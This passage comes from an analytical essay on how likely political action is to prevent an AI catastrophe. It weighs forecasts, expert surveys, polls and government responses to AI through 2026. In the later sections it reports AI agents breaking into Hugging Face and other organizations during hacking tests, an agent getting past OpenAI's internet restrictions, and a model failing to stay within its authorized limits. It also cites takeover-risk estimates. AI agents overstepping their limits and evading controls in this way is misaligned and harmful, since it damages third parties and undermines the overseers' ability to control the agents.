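The same paper discusses people's tendency to underestimate how quickly risks add up over time. If there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 63%, but some people might still say 1%. Estimates of r could easily contain the same mistake. Someone who sees a 1% chance that governments will adopt a ban this year may give the same answer for the next ten years, although the chance would be 9.6%.

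### How long a track record would have to be

Suppose a forecaster gives many unrelated events a 0.1% chance, and we want to know whether their true chance is 0.1% or 1%. We would learn very little from a hundred forecasts, because even if the true chance were 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none of the events happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 0.1% chance, and we want to test whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1%. We would need about 630 forecasts with known outcomes to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at 5% or less in either case. About six of the events should happen if the true chance is 1%, and probably one or none if it is 0.1%. We could conclude that the forecaster was right if at most two happened, and that 1% was closer if three or more did.

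Large errors are much easier to detect. About 30 forecasts are enough to tell a true chance of 1% from one of 15%, the rate at which Tetlock's "impossible" events happened. A track record can therefore show that a forecaster is wildly overconfident, but hardly anyone's could show that 0.1% is a better estimate than 1%.

Nobody could have such a record for global bans. Even Scharre and Lamberth's list of arms control attempts has only 44 entries. A forecaster could make 630 forecasts on other subjects, but skill at predicting elections or exchange rates may not carry over to predicting whether rival governments will give up a new technology.

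### Forecasts of an AI agreement

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from volunteers. It has no question about r, but it has several about the adoption of restrictions.

| Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | 144 |
| The US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | June 2026 | 40% | 106 |
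| At least three G7 countries take part in a new international AI safety organization before 2029 | July 2026 | 35% | 86 |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | August 2025 | 16% | 22 |
| They are party to one by 2035 | August 2025 | 25% | 22 |
| The policy response is insufficient, if AI kills more than a million people before 2050 | August 2025 | 78% | 34 |

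The 9% figure from Metaculus is the most useful, because "frontier" AI means the most advanced systems and the United States and China are the two leading developers. If there is a 9% chance of adoption, r can be 0.1% only if such an agreement would fail to avert the catastrophe about 99 times in 100. The forecast also covers less than three years, and if the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of adoption within ten years would be about 31%.

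Many agreements to "limit" AI would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, though. One prediction market on an international moratorium has much stricter rules, which require a binding or enforced policy that either halts the training of frontier systems beyond a certain capability or limits computing power enough to prevent human-level AI. The chance of a US-China agreement that strict must be below 9%.

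The Metaculus forecast also covers every possible future, whereas r covers only those in which a catastrophe would happen without political action. In those futures, governments might see more warning signs and be more willing to agree, but they might also have less time.

Small changes in a question's wording can make a large difference to forecasts. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 20% chance to Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* for 2030, and 37% for 2040. A month later, they gave 35% for 2030 and 71% for 2040 to Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which was only about whether the two countries would sign such a treaty. Governments sometimes sign a treaty without ratifying it, as the United States did with the nuclear test ban of 1996, so signing should be more likely than becoming a party. But only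 19 people had answered the question about signing, so a few different forecasters might have changed the result considerably.

Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic about a new international organization in *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. An organization that only did research would probably have little effect on r.

The forecast in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* about a disaster that kills more than a million people bears on Soares's argument about COVID. Its 78% chance of an insufficient response leaves a 22% chance of one that is good enough. If such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, as in the earlier example of a crisis, this route alone would add about 2.2 percentage points to r. However, only 34 people made forecasts, and they may have interpreted "insufficient" differently.

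Prediction markets have another problem with very small probabilities. Suppose a market puts the chance of a treaty in the next three years at 2%, and a trader is sure the true chance is almost zero. She can pay 98 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is no treaty, but she would earn only about 0.7% a year. She has little reason to make the trade, so the price may stay at 2% even if everyone thinks that is too high.

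Forecasts on the same question can also differ. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, for safety reasons. Its forecast, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), stood at 2.5% in June 2025. A play-money market on the same question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12% at one point, perhaps because people traded at a different time. A voluntary pause wouldn't count towards r, but a gap this size shows how hard it would be to tell 1% from 0.1% using such forecasts.

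In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, held a workshop that came closer to estimating how well policies would work. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and five or six answered a typical question. They thought that policies on AI hardware would lower the chance of having more than ten developers near the forefront in 2030 from 68% to 51%. Having fewer developers would make an agreement easier to reach and enforce, but this was a modest effect for a policy aimed at the part of the industry that is easiest to control.

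They also wrote a story about how a lasting pause could happen. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then proposes a treaty, and China joins to keep its access to advanced chips. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind, which was already unrealistic by 2025.

### Asking experts how well safeguards would work

Most surveys about catastrophic risk can't be used to calculate r, because respondents estimate only the overall chance of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organizers asked about catastrophes from pathogens but didn't collect written explanations, because these might have spread dangerous ideas. Without explanations, nobody can tell how much political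 action the participants expected.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters in 2025 about the danger of a human-caused epidemic, with and without safeguards. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then repeated the estimate for situations in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had acquired particular abilities.

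| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No further assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguards | 0.4% |

One kind of safeguard would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download and modify them, and to protect the models against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous help. Under the other, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

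With both safeguards, the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 68%. If we treat that 68% reduction as the safeguards' efficacy, r could be 0.1% only if the chance of adoption were about 0.15%. If the chance of adoption were instead 17%, the rate for American policies that the White House opposes, r would be between 11% and 12%.

These figures apply to epidemics, and there are good reasons not to use them for superintelligence. A safeguard that stops two thirds of dangerous attempts prevents many epidemics, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping two thirds of AI companies would achieve almost nothing. The experts also assumed the safeguards were in place, and some may have imagined better enforcement than governments would manage. The 68% reduction is calculated from two medians, so the typical expert may have expected a larger or smaller one.

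The experts' other forecasts are also a reason for caution. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey.

In a later study, forecasters made the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had help from AI, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI to complete all three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The median forecast was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists.

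The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor of 200. If people who think carefully about a subject can disagree this much about a small probability, a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% about politics isn't surprising, and neither estimate deserves much deference.

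The forecasters' estimates moved much closer together after they saw the results of the trial and one another's answers. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. People who disagree about r could try something similar, starting with an intermediate question that will soon have an answer, such as whether a particular law will pass.

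### Public support is only one step

Yudkowsky once misjudged public opinion in a way that a poll could have corrected. In March 2023, *Time* published his article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. The next day, he told an interviewer that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly."

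His assumption was wrong, at least about Americans. In a YouGov poll a few days later, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a differently worded question that spring and found 51% in favor and 25% against. The wording matters, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both polls.

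More recent polls have found similar attitudes. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That fall, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute wants people to oppose superintelligence, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but Gallup has no such interest.

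People can support a pause in a poll without having to give up a product they use, accept lower returns on their pensions or risk letting China get ahead. They may care much more about prices or health care when they vote. In the same interview, Yudkowsky also said he thought that waiting for more capable systems before asking for a halt could make it harder to achieve, because by then people would be using AI everywhere.

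Popular support should still raise the estimate of r somewhat. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals became policy about two and a half times as often when most affluent Americans supported them as when few did. If an AI ban followed the same pattern, learning that most people supported it wouldn't raise r from 0.1% to 1%. Yudkowsky said that nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem, and that he still thought everyone was going to die.

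### Biases on both sides

Political experts usually do well by predicting that things will stay the same. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no major treaty will nearly always be right, and may come to think treaties are impossible. Confidence also helps experts get attention, and Collins points out that sounding certain may matter more to a pundit's career than being accurate.

Campaigners have the opposite problem, because it is hard to raise money or recruit volunteers for something with a one in a thousand chance of working. They also spend much of their time with politicians who agreed to meet them and are probably more sympathetic than the rest. Yudkowsky has sounded more hopeful about politicians since he began campaigning for a treaty. This may be because he learned something from meeting them, or because the ones he met were unusually receptive.

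Pessimism about politics can also be convenient, because it gives researchers who enjoy technical work a reason not to lobby and donors a reason not to support a campaign that might embarrass them.

There is only weak evidence for dismissing AI researchers' opinions about politics because they aren't political scientists. Gardner and Tetlock think an attentive reader of a good news magazine can predict politics almost as well as a professor. Experts in Tetlock's study were no better at predicting events in their own fields than outside them, and the virologists made the worst predictions about laboratory work. The study of nuclear proliferation is an exception, and its subject is quite close to an AI treaty, so AI researchers who have never read about arms control should probably give some weight to the views of people who have.

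A greater difficulty is that nobody learns from their mistakes in forecasting global bans. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who gives a treaty a 0.1% chance may wait decades without learning whether 1% would have been more accurate. Researchers who talk mostly to one another can also share a mistaken belief for years, as some apparently did about public opinion.

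Combining many people's estimates often helps, because some of their errors cancel out. The average forecast of Tetlock's hedgehogs was more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs. Combining estimates helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake because they have read the same essays.

The method of averaging also matters when the estimates are far apart. Suppose three people put r at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The ordinary average is 7%, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 1.3%. The ordinary average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the three is correct but has no idea which. Most of the 7% comes from the optimist's 20%, so anyone who rejects the 7% figure needs a good reason to think the optimist is wrong.

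## What governments have done about AI since 2023

Governments have been responding to advanced AI for more than three years, and their response is more direct evidence about r than any comparison with another technology. The outcome is still unknown, so this case can't yet count as a success or a failure. But we can already see how far governments have gone and whether they moved faster once the danger became more visible.

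Some responses go much further than others. A hearing commits nobody to anything, and a company can break a voluntary promise without paying a fine. Even a binding law may go unenforced, or may only require companies to publish documents. To avert a catastrophe, political action eventually has to change what companies build.

| Kind of response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attention | The 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England; investigations in Congress; the US–China dialogue |
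| Voluntary commitment | Promises by seven companies at the White House in July 2023; the White House accord of September 2026 |
| Binding law | The EU's AI Act; state laws in California and New York |
| Enforcement | American controls on exports of advanced chips |
| A change in what companies build | Chip controls have probably limited Chinese companies; there is no known case of a government stopping an American company from training a model |

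### Binding laws and attempts to undo them

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now test a model, demand changes, take the model off the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

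A company that trained a dangerous system in the United States and used it only in its own offices could largely escape these powers, and Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't require anyone to put the system on sale. The Commission has had the powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it would use them against a major American company.

The EU has postponed another part of the same law. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. These rules have little to do with superintelligence, but the delay is a reason to be cautious about counting a law as a success before it applies.

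California needed two attempts to pass a law on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a weaker one, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, and neither law stops a company from training a more powerful model.

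Many state laws address other problems. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures that year and 131 new laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 12%, slightly below the 16% to 17% that the studies of American policy suggest for proposals with powerful opponents. But most of these bills were far less demanding than a halt. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that the association had asked him to veto.

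The US federal government has mostly moved away from regulating AI. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

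Congress is still arguing about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden them for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would strengthen the bill but could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as happened with guns.

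### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack when the agents in the test broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. No injuries were reported, but some people had expected this kind of near miss to make governments act.

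Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

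The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. California's law might not cover such an attack either, because it mostly defines a reportable loss of control as one that kills or injures someone.

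The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power could matter a great deal, because it would apply before a company released the model. The June draft came before the attack, so the attack can't be the only reason for the bill.

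In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies too, but Axios reported that its investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

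In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help Congress respond to future incidents. But on December 2, when Keith (2026) wrote *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and Lieu's bill was still in committee.

The attack drew a lot of attention and led to several serious proposals, but no binding federal restriction. Less than five months had passed, though, and Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The attack was also a much smaller shock than a disaster with many deaths, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to one.

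### The president's position

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors might still find problems that lead to a law later, if their findings become public.

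Trump has repeatedly rejected anything stronger. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general. In the same speech, he said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

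The president's opposition matters more than most people's because he can veto laws until the next president takes office in January 2029. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues, policy changed significantly on only 17% of the issues where the White House defended existing policy.

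### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November", while China said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

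The United States and China had already held their first exchange in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent described plans for the next one in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help inspectors decide whether a model broke an agreement.

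It is unclear whether the November exchange between the United States and China happened. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) said the two governments had confirmed it for November 27, but there seem to be no published reports from the following days that they held or postponed it. In the Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published three days before that date, a legal scholar urged the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

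Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

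Talks like these sometimes come before restrictions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty to ban most nuclear tests. But they had already been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, whereas neither the United States nor China has proposed limiting its own AI development.

The United States has been more willing to restrict China's AI companies than its own, though not consistently. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although the companies hadn't shipped any of them. In November 2026, after reports that an Nvidia customer had helped smuggle restricted chips to China, the government tightened the rules on renting computing power abroad and added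 seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties supported adding further restrictions to the annual defense bill.

Rivalry is the main reason for these rules, and a country that wants to win a race may restrict its opponent while speeding up its own AI development. But the rules would also make some parts of an AI treaty easier to enforce. For example, Nvidia now plans to require some foreign data centers to verify the location of its chips, which treaty inspectors would need to know.

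### Pauses that no government ordered

In 2026, companies did change what they were building. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company then paused other training of its most capable models and their use of outside tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

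Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. In August, it reported it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

No law required any of these pauses. A company's own decision to stop lowers c but does not raise r, though the companies may have stopped partly because they feared new laws. Before OpenAI announced its first pause, members of Congress had introduced two bills that could let the government halt the company's work. Hawley had opened his investigation before the second pause.

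The companies also had their own strong reasons to pause. A developer whose agents attack other businesses may lose customers and face lawsuits, and it can't safely continue a training run it doesn't control. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on August 28, while political pressure was still growing, so the pressure probably wasn't the main cause of the first pause.

If OpenAI had a 70% chance of pausing without political pressure and an 80% chance with it, political action would account for ten of the 80 percentage points, or an eighth. Only internal documents or testimony could show whether the true share was larger.

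OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules, which would apply to its competitors. DuPont took a similar position in 1986, when it supported international limits on CFCs. If the leading AI companies wanted a strict law, industry opposition, one of the main obstacles to passing it, would be much smaller. But the companies could also use their influence to weaken the law.

### Persuading officials or replacing them

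People who want stricter laws disagree about how to get them. Some try to persuade officials, hoping that enough of them will recognize the danger and act. Kuperman argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that this won't work unless politicians fear losing their seats. Replying to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman asks how a global ban could pass without a political movement behind it.

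Kuperman gives three examples of policies that stalled. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have favored ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, but it remains in place. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans each year, yet the government didn't ban the main type until 2024. Kuperman thinks politicians will be just as slow on AI because they know little about it, companies lobby them, and they don't expect a machine to take their jobs.

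Kuperman chose these three policies because they had stalled, so they can't show how often popular policies stall. Two of them are also less discouraging than they look. About half the states have legalized marijuana without waiting for Congress. A court overturned regulators' 1989 ban on most uses of asbestos, but American asbestos use has still fallen by more than 99% since the 1970s, largely because of lawsuits, narrower rules and public alarm. Such gradual progress would be much less useful against a technology if losing control of it even once could be catastrophic.

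Kuperman proposes electing Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, as president. One commenter argued that persuading ordinary candidates would be a better plan if it had a 10% chance of getting the eventual president to accept a treaty, and a candidate who already supported one had only a 1% chance of winning. Kuperman replied that campaigners could do both, and that politicians wouldn't listen until a candidacy had drawn attention to the issue. If a candidacy that was unlikely to win raised the chance of persuading the eventual president from 5% to 10%, that increase would be worth five times as much as the 1% chance of victory.

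The midterm elections provided some support for Kuperman's general argument. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of respondents in one exit poll named AI and data centers as an important reason for their vote, and voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centers. The exit poll is harder to dismiss than polls of general opinion on AI because respondents were explaining their votes. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and William Lawrence, who called for a pause in AI development, both won seats in the House.

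Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and noise rather than extinction, and Democrats might have won without AI. Changing votes directly is also hard. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose. This is discouraging for safety campaigners, but it also suggests that the AI industry's election spending may achieve less than the industry hopes.

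Others think a lack of political will matters more than a lack of ideas. The FRONTIER Act supports this view in one respect, since it already includes an emergency power to stop dangerous development and lacks only the votes to pass. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will could achieve. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies make little effort, and about 7% under a strong international agreement. He has since estimated a smaller reduction.

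If the original figures were right, such an agreement would avert about 84% of the takeovers. For r to be 0.1%, the chance of adoption would then have to be only about 0.12%. But people can easily use "political will" as a name for whatever was missing when governments failed to act. Even leaders determined to stop superintelligence would still need to know which training runs to prohibit and how to find secret ones.

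### How much the record should change an estimate

The calculation used earlier for COVID also works here, with more pessimistic starting assumptions. Suppose r is 20% in a responsive world and 0.1% in an unresponsive one. Someone who gives the responsive world only a 10% chance starts with an average of:

r = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

Now suppose something happens that is three times as likely in the responsive world. The chance that the world is responsive rises to:

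(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%

The average r then rises to 5.1%. If the event is only a third as likely in the responsive world, the chance of being in that world falls to 3.6%, and r falls to 0.8%.

The next table applies the same formula to possible events. The ratios are guesses, and each row starts again from 2.1%.

| Possible event | Likelihood in the responsive world compared with the unresponsive one | r afterwards |
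|---|---|---|
| The US and China accept limits on training and let inspectors verify them | 20 times | 14% |
| Congress lets the government halt dangerous development before release | 5 times | 7.2% |
| The European Commission makes a major company change or withdraw a model | 3 times | 5.1% |
| Another serious AI incident leads to no new law within two years | One half | 1.1% |
| Congress overrides state safety laws and puts nothing in their place | One third | 0.8% |
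| The EU repeals its powers over general-purpose models without using them | One fifth | 0.5% |

Even a government that would never restrict AI might hold hearings, invite companies to sign a voluntary accord or agree to more talks. Much of what governments have done so far is of this kind, so it should hardly change the estimate of how likely political action is to prevent a catastrophe.

The lack of a federal law after the Hugging Face attack is also weak evidence. Suppose the chance of passing one within five months was 20% in the responsive world and 2% in the unresponsive one. Because failure was likely in both worlds, r falls only to about 1.8%. If the midterm results were one and a half times as likely in the responsive world, taking both pieces of evidence into account would put r at about 2.5%.

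The Kill Switch Act, the Senate investigation and the House caucus all followed the same attack, and people in Congress influence one another, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Treating two such reactions as independent, each three times as likely in the responsive world, would raise r to about 10%. If the first reaction guaranteed the second, r should rise only to 5.1%.

The result also depends on the value of r in the responsive world. If it were only 5%, the starting average would be 0.6%, and evidence three times as likely in that world would raise the average to just 1.3%. A pessimist can therefore accept that governments are starting to respond and still expect them to fail because their restrictions would be too weak or too late.

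Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put their understanding on military AI in writing or agree to limits on AI training. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Lieu and Trahan will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
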